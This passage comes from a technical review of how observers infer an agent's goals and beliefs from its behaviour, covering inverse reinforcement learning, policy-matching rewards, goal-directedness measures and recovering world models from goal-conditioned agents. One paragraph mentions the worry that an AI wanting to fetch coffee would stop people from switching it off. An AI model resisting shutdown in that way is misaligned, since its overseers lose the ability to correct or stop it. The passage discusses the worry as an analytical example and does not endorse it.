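| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning from scratch produced the best predictions but recovered almost nothing of the goal, as we would expect from the theorem. An observer who judged these methods by their predictions would choose the worst one for inferring what the agent wants.

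With an assumption to start from, learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, which reduced its accuracy. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for the optimal agent rose to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages across all twelve agents are less discouraging, since the exact calculation scored only 71.9%, mainly because it failed badly on some of the noisy agents. All of the agents were simulated, with biases that researchers already knew how to write down, so the results are weak evidence about how well the method would work on people.

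### The cost of assuming the wrong planner

A bias need not hide an agent's goal if the observer knows about it. The difficulty arises when the observer is wrong about how the agent decides. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which an agent is close to a hole, with one reward above it and another below. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows it is optimistic can tell which reward that is.

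Skalse and Abate consider some error of this kind unavoidable. They derive exact conditions for how far an agent's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before an observer's inferences go wrong.

Some wrong assumptions about how an agent decides do little harm. Suppose an observer assumes the agent's mistakes follow a softmax rule, but they actually follow some other pattern in which the agent still takes the best action more often than any other in every state. Under softmax, a more frequent action is a better one, so the observer will infer a reward that makes the same actions best. The inferred strengths of the preferences may be wrong, but a machine trained on this reward would still take the best actions in the same environment. Assuming the wrong softmax temperature is just as harmless for this purpose.

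Other errors grow quickly. Suppose a student spends half of her free evenings studying for an exam seven weeks away and takes the rest off, so the two options must be worth the same to her now. If an evening off is worth 1 and her weekly discount factor is 0.9, an evening of study must be worth $1/0.9^7$, or about 2.1, on the day of the exam. If her discount factor is really 0.5, it must be worth 128. An observer who assumed 0.9 would then wrongly think that, on the day of the exam, she would lose by trading three evenings off for the benefit of one evening of study.

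A small error in the predicted behaviour can also cause a large error in the reward. In a driving game where steering off a bridge is 20 units worse than staying on it, a softmax player with $T=1$ would steer off about once in 500 million choices. If the player's finger also slips once in every thousand choices, however much is at stake, an observer who leaves out the slips mispredicts the player's behaviour by only a tenth of a percentage point. But that observer would infer a difference in value of $\log(999)$, or about 6.9, instead of 20, so a machine trained on the inferred reward would drive off the bridge for a bonus of 7.

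Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about which options the agent had could be catastrophic in some cases.

### Misreading an opponent

The agents so far have had no stake in what the observer concludes. In a negotiation, each side tries to understand the other, and a mistake can harm both. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* shows this with the *ultimatum game*. A Proposer offers a Responder a share of some money. If the Responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and otherwise neither gets anything. In experiments, people often reject small offers, even though a small amount is better than nothing.

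A Responder might reject a small offer because she hates unfair treatment, or because she expects to play again and wants a reputation for refusing such offers. In Clifton's model, any share $s$ below 40% counts as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer is worth $s-F$ to the Responder, where $F$ is her dislike of unfairness, and rejecting it is worth $I$, the future benefit she expects from her reputation. She therefore accepts only if $s$ is greater than $F+I$.

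Suppose $F$ is 0.15 and $I$ is 0.05. She rejects offers below 20%, and would do the same if $F$ were 0.05 and $I$ were 0.15. A Proposer who watched any number of these games would learn the sum of $F$ and $I$, but not how it divides between them.

The Proposer then meets her in a game that both know will not be repeated. Reputation no longer matters, so she will accept anything above 15%. But suppose the Proposer began by thinking it 90% likely that she cared mainly about her reputation, in which case she would now accept anything above 5%. The games he has watched give him no reason to change his mind. If he offers just over 5%, he thinks he has a 90% chance of keeping 95% of the money, for an expected share of 85.5%. If he offers just over 15%, he is sure to keep 85%. So he makes the lower offer, she rejects it, and they both get nothing.

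Clifton acknowledges that he chose the 90% to produce this result. The Proposer makes the mistake only if he is more than 89.5% confident in the wrong explanation, since $0.85/0.95\approx0.895$. If the Proposer had thought both explanations equally likely, he would have offered just over 15% and she would have accepted. He could also have avoided the mistake by watching her in games that she knew were not repeated, because those games would have revealed $F$ on its own.

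In real conflicts, such evidence may be hard to get. Clifton points out that a negotiator has more explanations to separate than an observer does, because he also has to consider what the other side thinks about him and what it thinks he thinks. The other side may also want to prevent him from separating them. A country that would give in to a threat gains by acting like one that would not, and if it does this well, others cannot tell from its past behaviour which kind it is. Clifton suggests that designers of AI systems that will negotiate should carefully choose the systems' initial assumptions about other agents, and make sure that the systems can weigh many explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Weighing that many explanations may take more computation than a realistic system has available.

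## Why any behaviour can be given a goal

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's planner can attribute any goal to the agent. Assuming a planner does not fully solve this problem. Even if the agent always does what is best for its goal, we can find a goal that fits anything it does by writing a reward for behaving that way.

### Turning a policy into a reward

A short program can do this for any deterministic policy $\pi$. Let $h$ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and let $a$ be its next action. The program runs the policy on each part of the history and checks whether the agent has always done what the policy would do:

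$$r_\pi(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a=\pi(h)\text{ and every earlier action in }h\text{ also matches }\pi,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is a policy-matching reward. The program is a *wrapper* because it uses only the policy's inputs and outputs. An agent that departs from $\pi$ once gets no reward from then on, so an agent that maximises reward never departs from it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the same construction to show that some reward would make an agent behave as its user intends. It takes the set of all histories in which the agent behaves well, and rewards the agent if and only if its own history belongs to that set. This proves that a suitable reward exists, although the paper adds that learning one from a reasonable amount of data is a separate problem. The construction works equally well for bad behaviour.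 If the set instead contains the histories of a robot that walks into walls, walking into walls becomes optimal.

The reward has to depend on the whole history when the agent can end the task. Suppose the policy is to walk to a door and leave, and the agent gets 1 for every step that matches this policy, regardless of its earlier steps. Once it is at the door, leaving earns 1 and ends the task. Stepping back earns 0, but the next step towards the door earns 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9, going back and forth forever earns a discounted total of about 4.7. An agent that maximises this reward would never leave. If the agent instead loses all later reward after one wrong step, it leaves as soon as it reaches the door.

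Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 20°C and off otherwise. Its policy-matching reward fits perfectly, but we can't use it to predict anything we couldn't already predict from the policy, because we have to run the policy to calculate the reward. If an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, we can predict from either one that it will start cooling a cold room, but using the reward takes an extra step. If someone adds an output that opens a window, neither the policy nor the reward covers it.

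The same trick works on a record of past behaviour. If a man decides each of a thousand turns by tossing a coin, a reward for taking exactly those turns makes his walk optimal, but it doesn't help us predict his next turn.

### A goal that fits and a goal that explains

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on when to think of an AI system as pursuing a goal, suggests a stricter standard. A goal counts if we can predict what the agent will do in new situations by working out what would best achieve the goal. "Human well-being" can meet this standard, but the essay excludes "the particular policy <x>" and "pick actions that start with the letter A".

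People worry that an AI that wants to fetch coffee will stop them from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. This is a prediction about a new situation, and it follows only if the goal of fetching coffee explains the machine's behaviour. Every machine's behaviour maximises some reward, so we can't use that fact alone to predict how a machine will respond to an off switch.

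By this standard, "keep the room near 20°C" partly explains the thermostat. Someone who knew only this goal could predict its behaviour in any house with ordinary heating, but would be wrong about the house with the air conditioner. A goal can therefore explain behaviour more or less well, even though every deterministic policy has some goal that fits it exactly.

An observer who sees only behaviour can't rule out the policy-matching reward on the grounds that it plays no part in causing the thermostat's actions. The reward may not be the thermostat's real goal for that reason, but showing this would take evidence about the causes inside the thermostat.

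### Goals that are shorter than policies

One way to exclude policy-matching rewards is to require that goals be simple. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a measure of this kind. A commenter objected that turning a policy into a reward that matches it adds only a small constant to the policy's description length. An observer could therefore attribute to any policy a goal that takes barely longer to describe than the policy itself.

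Kosoy replied that by her standard this penalty is enormous, because a goal should count only if it is much shorter than the policy it explains. The commenter doubted that a goal could ever be much shorter, since any way of shortening the reward would also shorten the policy. Kosoy answered that this is true of policy-matching rewards but not of others. For example, a program that plays Go well may contain millions of numbers that look arbitrary, while the rules and the aim of winning fit on a page.

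Length alone won't do, however. A program for the optimal policy needs only the goal, the agent's beliefs and a short instruction to take the best action, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. Kosoy therefore used a measure of complexity, $C$, that also charges for computing time and memory. Her definition of goal-directed intelligence amounts to

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U,\zeta}\Big[\min_{\pi'}C(\pi')-C(U)-D(\zeta)\Big].$$

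Here $U$ is a utility function, $\zeta$ is what the agent believes about its environment, and $D(\zeta)$ measures how complicated that belief is. The minimum is over all policies $\pi'$ that would do at least as well as $\pi$ if the belief were true. A policy scores highly if it does so well at some simple goal that no simple policy that takes little compute could match it. A policy-matching reward gives a score of about zero, because it is as complex as the policy. The term $D(\zeta)$ also prevents a policy from scoring highly just because we can attribute to the agent a simple goal and a belief that any departure from its policy would lead to disaster.

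Kosoy also has a measure of how intelligent a policy is relative to one particular goal:

$$g(\pi\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi')\ge\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi)\,\big].$$

This measure expresses, in bits, the probability that a policy drawn at random from some distribution $\xi$ would do at least as well. Each halving of that probability adds one bit.

Suppose a mouse passes ten junctions, each with cheese on one side, and random policies toss a coin at each, making all 1,024 sequences of turns equally likely. If the mouse finds all ten pieces, it scores 10 bits, because only one sequence does as well. If it finds eight, it scores 4.2 bits, because 56 sequences do at least as well. For the goal of avoiding cheese, the same mouse scores only 0.02 bits, because 1,013 sequences avoid at least as much. An observer using these scores can distinguish a goal from its opposite, which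 Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could not, but only by assuming that the mouse is good at getting what it wants.

Every sequence of turns scores 10 bits relative to its own policy-matching reward, so we also need to subtract the length of the goal's description. With a thousand junctions, a mouse that finds all the cheese scores 1,000 bits, minus perhaps 50 for describing the goal. A mouse that follows a fixed list of random turns also scores 1,000 bits relative to a reward for following the list, but describing that reward takes about 1,000 bits, so its net score is about zero.

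The result still depends on $\xi$. A mouse that always turns left scores 1,000 relative to the goal of always turning left, which has a very short description. We can correct this by making simple policies more likely in $\xi$, so that many random policies also always turn left. But the mouse that finds all the cheese may also lose most of its score, because "go towards the smell" is a simple policy. Under this correction, only agents that solve hard problems keep a high score.

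Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs, which she contrasted with Armstrong's view that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone. A commenter pointed out that two different goals might have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that the observer need not identify the goal, so long as they can produce behaviour that serves it. She later said that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

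### A goal and a believed world as one object

In Kosoy's definition, the observer chooses the goal and the belief together. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) combines goal and belief into a single mathematical object. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we can take an *intentional stance* towards a system, predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

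A *teleo-environment* receives the agent's actions and sends back what the agent senses. It also produces a success signal that the agent doesn't see. The agent aims to succeed at least once. The teleo-environment represents the world as the agent supposedly believes it to be, which may be nothing like the real one. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to the agent if the agent's policy gives the highest possible probability of success in it.

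McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such reading. It may be trivial, such as one where the reward is always zero and success is equally likely whatever the agent does. They also find that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic.

Both halves of this result have short proofs. A deterministic policy is the only best one in a world where the first departure from it removes all chance of success. This is the wrapper again, but the policy is now hidden in the agent's beliefs. A random policy can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies. If tossing a coin between left and right is optimal, then always going left must be just as good.

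The second half depends on the agent having a memory. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she misses her exit. Tossing a coin at each exit gives her a one in four chance of taking the right one, which is the best she can do. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that the best policy for a forgetful agent can be random.

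They call their result a "no-go theorem" for recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. Every deterministic system is the ideal pursuer of some goal in some imagined world, so no such feature can separate agents from other deterministic systems.

### Beliefs that assume failure

Once an observer attributes a goal and beliefs to an agent, the beliefs should change as the agent learns. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, what remains of the policy after some experience is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but the observer must also treat the agent as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has not learned this.

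Suppose a woman has to get a message to a client who is probably in London (a 90% chance) but may be in Paris instead. She writes to the London office, does not learn whether he is there, and can send one more letter. If he is in London, he already has the message. So she writes to Paris, which makes it certain that he gets it, whereas a second letter to London would leave the chance at 90%.

An observer who sees only the second letter, and assumes that she wants it to arrive, will conclude that she thinks the client is in Paris. She would believe this if she had learned that her first letter had failed. Another observer can say that she still thinks he is 90% likely to be in London, but that a letter has no value to her if he already has the message. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always give this second kind of reading. The observer changes the teleo-environment so that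 success can happen only once, and the agent's beliefs then follow the ordinary version of Bayes' rule.

Both readings fit everything she does from then on, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she has an unusual belief about the client or an unusual goal for her letter. In the weather bets, an observer could calculate the probability of rain by assuming how much the money was worth. Here, too, the observer can infer a belief only by assuming a goal, and the right goal depends on what happened before the observer started watching.

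Interpretations of a single policy can also vary much more than in the classical theories of choice, where a fairly simple transformation turns one interpretation into another. McGregor and colleagues don't rank these interpretations. They doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that a theory of limited reasoning could exclude such explanations, but they have only begun to develop one.

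### Agents and devices

To rank explanations, an observer needs something to compare them with. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare explanations by goals with explanations by rules. A *device* follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an *agent* takes actions that serve a goal. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can use Bayes' rule to calculate

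$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability of the behaviour under all the goals considered, and $M_d$ is the average under all the rules. Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in placing the thermostat on the borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device model, the triangle can react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. In the agent model, it wants one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The numbers below are negative logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so lower is better and a gap of 2.3 means odds of ten to one.

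| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (92%) |

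These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on which explanations the observer included. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only if the observer allows agents to switch goals. With fixed goals, its score as an agent is 92.1, and the observer would judge it to be a device. The triangle that turned at walls might have wanted to avoid them, but the list of possible goals contained only balloons.

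Making the lists as broad as possible causes a different problem. If the devices include every computer program, weighted by length, then one of them contains the agent's goal and a procedure for pursuing it. Explaining the behaviour by a goal can then score better than explaining it by a device by at most a constant. Penalising devices for computing time helps, because the penalty covers the time such a device spends planning. But if agents aren't penalised for planning, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for agents to compensate, for example by counting the length of the goal twice. A reward constructed to match a policy would then be counted as about twice as long as the policy.

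### Doing better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random behaviour as the baseline instead of rules. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the improvement in predicting an agent's actions that comes from assuming it pursues a utility function $U$:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac1n\Big)\Big].$$

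Here $n$ is the number of available actions and $\pi_\beta$ is the softmax policy for $U$ at temperature $1/\beta$. Choosing the best $\beta$ allows for agents of any level of competence, and means the score doesn't change when we rescale the utility or add a constant to it.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The softmax policy that goes towards the cheese equally often predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero.

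For the mouse with ten junctions, we can convert MEG into bits and compare it with Kosoy's measure. In both cases the goal is to find cheese.

| Pieces of cheese found | Kosoy's measure | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

A mouse that avoids all the cheese gets the top score on MEG, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and suggest that anyone who prefers to can put a minus sign on the score.

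The thermostat shows how much the baseline matters. If its rule is the single best one for keeping a room near 20°C, MEG gives it the highest possible score because its actions are far from random. Orseau and colleagues' method treats it as a borderline case because a simple rule predicts the same actions.

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues measure an agent's goal-directedness by its highest score across all utility functions of some chosen variables, such as the agent's location. They exclude the agent's own actions from these variables, because otherwise a utility function could reward exactly what the policy does, and every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so they think measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would reveal little.

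They tried the measure on a grid where an agent had to reach a corner while the wind pushed it towards a cliff. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. They then took an agent that always acted optimally and made its task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. Its score for the true goal fell because more policies would now succeed. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent went to the nearest target squares and so appeared to want only those. An observer who trusted the highest score would have attributed too narrow a goal to the agent.

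If an agent's actions can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's events is at least as high as its score for next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting until next week, but can't tell whether the agent values tomorrow's events for their own sake or only as a means.

### The observer's part in the measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. They begin with the unusual cases of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none, which can't do better than wander, and a stone that craves cheese, which can't do better than lie still. MEG gives both a score of zero, even though the mouse may want cheese very much. These cases rightly warn against treating a low score as evidence of having no goal, as MacDermott and colleagues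 also do. But when an agent can't affect an outcome, its behaviour gives an observer no evidence of whether it wants that outcome, so no other behavioural measure would do better.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may or may not care about eating it today. The observer has to decide which of these descriptions to include, and the decision can change the score completely. Suppose the cheese is on the left half of the time and on the right the other half, and the mouse always finds it. The mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69 if the observer measures whether it gets cheese, but zero if the observer measures which side it ends up on, because it goes to each side equally often.

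Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the maze. Each mouse's best move may now depend on what the other does, and the observer has to assume either that they cooperate or that they compete. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, and is not a property of the system alone.

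Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they already defined agency relative to an observer. The scores are still not arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the baseline will calculate the same number, just as two observers who agree on a planner will infer the same differences in value. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

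Looking inside the system may not remove the need for such assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They suggest that too many different sets of numbers can serve the same goal for the goal to be recognisable from them. The test covered only simple networks and their raw numbers, so it doesn't show that every method of looking inside would fail.

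## What a wrapper can recover by asking and comparing

A wrapper has access only to an agent's inputs and outputs, but unlike a passive observer, it can often choose the inputs. Some agents are *goal-conditioned*, meaning they take a goal as an input and act to achieve it. A wrapper around such an agent can set the goal and then only has to infer the agent's beliefs.

### Bets on a sticking door

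Suppose a warehouse robot accepts any goal that someone can write as a precise instruction. A wrapper wants to know how likely the robot thinks a sticking door is to open when pushed. It gives the robot the following goal, which the robot can meet in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times, or
- turn right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

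The door swings shut after each push, and the robot cannot make it open more or less often, so its only real decision is the first turn. That turn shows which outcome it considers more likely. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into an algorithm in *General agents contain world models*. The wrapper offers the goal with successive values of $k$ and finds the smallest at which the robot turns left.

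If the robot thinks that each push has a chance $p$ of opening the door, it gives $r$ openings in $n$ pushes the binomial probability

$$\frac{n!}{r!\,(n-r)!}\,p^r(1-p)^{n-r}.$$

For $p=0.3$ and $n=10$, adding up these probabilities gives the following bets:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
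| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

The robot switches at $k=3$. A robot that always makes the better bet switches there only if it puts the chance of the door opening between 26% and 36%, so the wrapper has learned roughly what the robot believes. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the same robot would switch at 30, which narrows the range to about one percentage point. (The published algorithm subtracts a half from $k$ before dividing by $n$, which gives 25% here. The difference matters less as $n$ grows.)

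The robot's first turn already reveals the bet, so the wrapper does not have to wait for it to push the door. The wrapper can also find the switch among ten pushes with four questions, rather than trying every $k$, by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the remaining range. Repeating this search for every state, action and possible next state recovers the robot's whole picture of how its world works. In a world with 20 states and five actions, it takes about 8,000 questions to recover all 2,000 probabilities.

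### Why the goal has to be known

These bets resemble the bets on the weather, in which an observer could not separate a woman's probability for rain from how much a dollar would be worth to her if it rained. The wrapper avoids that problem because it set the goal itself, so both ways of meeting the goal count as the same success.

The problem returns if the robot does not fully adopt the goal it receives. Suppose it likes seeing the door open, and values a success on the right-hand branch twice as much as one on the left. At $k=3$, turning right is now worth $2\times0.35=0.70$ and turning left 0.65, so the robot turns right and does not switch until $k=4$. A wrapper that assumed equal values would estimate that the robot gives the door a 36% to 45% chance of opening, when the robot actually believes the chance is 30%.

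Some of the questions test whether the robot pursues the goal it is given. The door cannot open more than ten times in ten pushes, so at $k=10$ any robot that pursues the goal must turn left, whatever it believes about the door. A robot that always did the opposite of what it was told would turn right. If the robot treats this question like the others, a wrapper can therefore rule out this perfect failure, which an observer who doesn't control the goal can never do.

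Richens and colleagues present their result as a complement to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model, and their algorithm works out the model from a policy and its goals. They also point out a parallel with Amin and Singh's result that recovering a reward requires behaviour in several environments, because recovering the environment requires behaviour under several goals.

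### True probabilities and believed ones

The wrapper can use the switch at $k=3$ to learn about the door or the robot, depending on what it assumes. Richens and colleagues mainly wanted the true probabilities, so they assumed the agent is good at achieving its goals in the real world. If the robot bets well and switches at 3, the door really opens on about 30% of pushes, and a wrapper that has never observed the door could learn this from the robot.

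To recover beliefs instead, the wrapper assumes that the agent's choices are close to the best ones according to the agent's own model. The algorithm and the mathematics stay the same. A robot that wrongly believes the door opens on 60% of pushes will switch at $k=6$, and the wrapper will infer that mistaken belief. Under the assumption about real-world success, the wrapper would have inferred something false about the door from the same switch. Someone who can push the door a few dozen times can find out which assumption to drop.

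Both assumptions are weaker than Savage's axioms in one respect, because Savage needed the agent to rank every possible act, while a wrapper uses only the act the agent chooses. But a wrapper also requires an agent that takes instructions, which Savage did not. Most people and animals do not accept goals about the number of times a door opens, so the method suits machines better than the subjects economists and psychologists usually study.

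### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents sometimes bet badly. Richens and colleagues allow for this with a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal up to a certain complexity, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible. If $\delta=0.5$, the robot may make any bet that is at least half as likely to win as the better one. In the table, it could turn either way at $k=2$, where the chances are 38% and 62%, and at $k=3$, where they are 65% and 35%, so its first left turn could come at $k=2$, 3 or 4.

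In general, if the robot turns right at $k-1$ and left at $k$, it must give "at most $k$" and "at least $k$" a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$ each. For a perfect agent this is one half, so $k$ is the median number of openings. For other agents, $k$ can lie further from the centre, but not too far, because a version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of landing $t$ or more standard deviations to one side of the average to $1/(1+t^2)$. It follows that $k$ is within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the average. Since the average is $np$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, dividing by $n$ gives a limit on the error of the estimate $\hat p=k/n$:

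$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a door that opens 30% of the time, the limit on the error is 14 percentage points with ten pushes and a perfect agent, and 20 points if $\delta=0.5$. With 1,000 pushes, it is under five points even if $\delta=0.9$, which means the agent manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate. A wrapper can therefore recover an accurate model of the world from such an agent, provided the agent keeps up that rate on long enough goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to achieve a wide range of long goals must have learned an accurate model of its world.

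Rare events are an exception. With ten pushes, a robot that thinks the door has less than a 6.7% chance of opening on each push will bet on no openings. So the wrapper cannot distinguish a belief of 5% from one of zero, and the robot does not need to distinguish them to achieve the goal.

The theorem also requires that the world is finite, that its rules do not change over time, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent must eventually be able to get from any state to any other, because the robot must be able to return to the door after every push. The agent must also always take the same action when it faces the same history and goal.

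Agents that care only about the next step reveal much less. Suppose the goal is to be in the next room one step from now, and the robot can push the door or wait for someone else to open it. If it pushes, it thinks pushing is at least as likely to work as waiting, but both chances could be tiny or both close to one. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices that place no limit on any single transition probability. The wrapper needs goals with several stages to compare one chance with a known multiple or power of another.

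### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned about their world from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The wrapper then gave the agents a choice between two bets, one that a particular result would happen on every try in a run, and the other that it would never happen in a run of a different length. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

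| Depth setting for the questions | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experienced agents gave better answers. Longer questions also reduced the errors, but only up to a point, probably because the agents' own beliefs were imperfect. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and a frequency based on 100 tries is typically wrong by a few percentage points. Even a wrapper that read the agent's beliefs perfectly would reproduce those errors.

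Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the results. The algorithm still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, but the agents were easy subjects because each calculated its bets from an explicit model of its world, which the wrapper could not see. The experiment shows that a wrapper can recover a model that researchers have put into an agent. For agents without an explicit model, the evidence is the theorem, which applies under stricter conditions.

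### Random choices, hidden states and shorter questions

Two papers from 2026 relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The wrapper now finds the last $k$ at which the robot turns right at least as often as left, which requires measuring how often the robot makes each turn. The failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that knew nothing about the door could win half of its bets by always tossing a coin, and that is at least half of the best possible rate. The error limit is also somewhat larger. For a door that opens 30% of the time, 1,000 pushes and $\delta=0.2$, it is 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.6.

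Cifuentes also shows that the questions can be much simpler. The original goal sorts the 1,024 possible orders of success and failure in ten pushes into two groups. A simpler goal offers only two sequences, such as the door opening on a single push or staying shut $s$ times in a row. A robot that thinks the door opens 30% of the time will bet on three failures in a row (a 34% chance) over one success, but not on four (24%). It must therefore believe that $p$ is between 27.6% and 31.8%, a narrower range than the ten-push question gave. For agents that do not randomise and have a failure rate below one half, Cifuentes proves that the error with such goals shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

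Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the agent does not need to see the state of its world. Even a blind robot has to know how likely the door is to open to choose the better bet. After the first turn it can move at random, since it will eventually push the door ten times and the goal sets no deadline. It may never find out that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if the goal rewarded speed.

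The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of what really happens. If the goals concern only what the robot observes, and everything looks the same to it, it can achieve them without knowing anything about the door. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) finds that, for goals of this kind, a low failure rate does not reveal the transition probabilities. For example, if two rooms look exactly alike and lead to the same places, no bet about observations depends on how often the robot passes from one to the other. Success does require a memory that distinguishes histories with different consequences. If a red light ten minutes ago means that the door is now locked, a robot that bets well on the door must retain some trace of the light.

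For agents that see everything, Nayebi replaces the limit on the worst failure with a limit on the average one. This suits real agents better and covers cases like the experiment, but longer questions can no longer bring the limit on the average error below the average failure rate. If that rate is 4%, the recovered probabilities may be wrong by four percentage points on average, however many pushes the questions involve, because the agent's failures may be concentrated on the few transitions it misunderstands.

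### Predicting behaviour after the world changes

Once the wrapper has recovered the agent's transition probabilities, it can predict how a competent agent will pursue a new goal in the same world. Predicting how the agent will respond to changes in the world is harder, because the same probabilities are compatible with different beliefs about what causes what.

Suppose a kitchen robot knows that pressing a switch makes an oven hot and turns on its light, and that otherwise the oven is cold and dark. It may believe that the heat turns on the light, as in an ordinary oven with an indicator lamp, or that the light heats the oven, as in a toy oven with a hot bulb. Both beliefs give the same probabilities for the outcomes of every action, so no question about the switch can reveal which one the robot holds. If someone wires the light to stay on and asks for a hot oven, a robot with the first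 belief will press the switch, but one with the second won't, because it expects the light to heat the oven.

Richens and colleagues make this point about any two parts of the state that change at the same step. They contrast their theorem with Richens and Everitt's 2024 result that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must also have learned the causal relations. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. For a wrapper, this means that an agent's success at many goals in one environment is not evidence of how it will cope in others.

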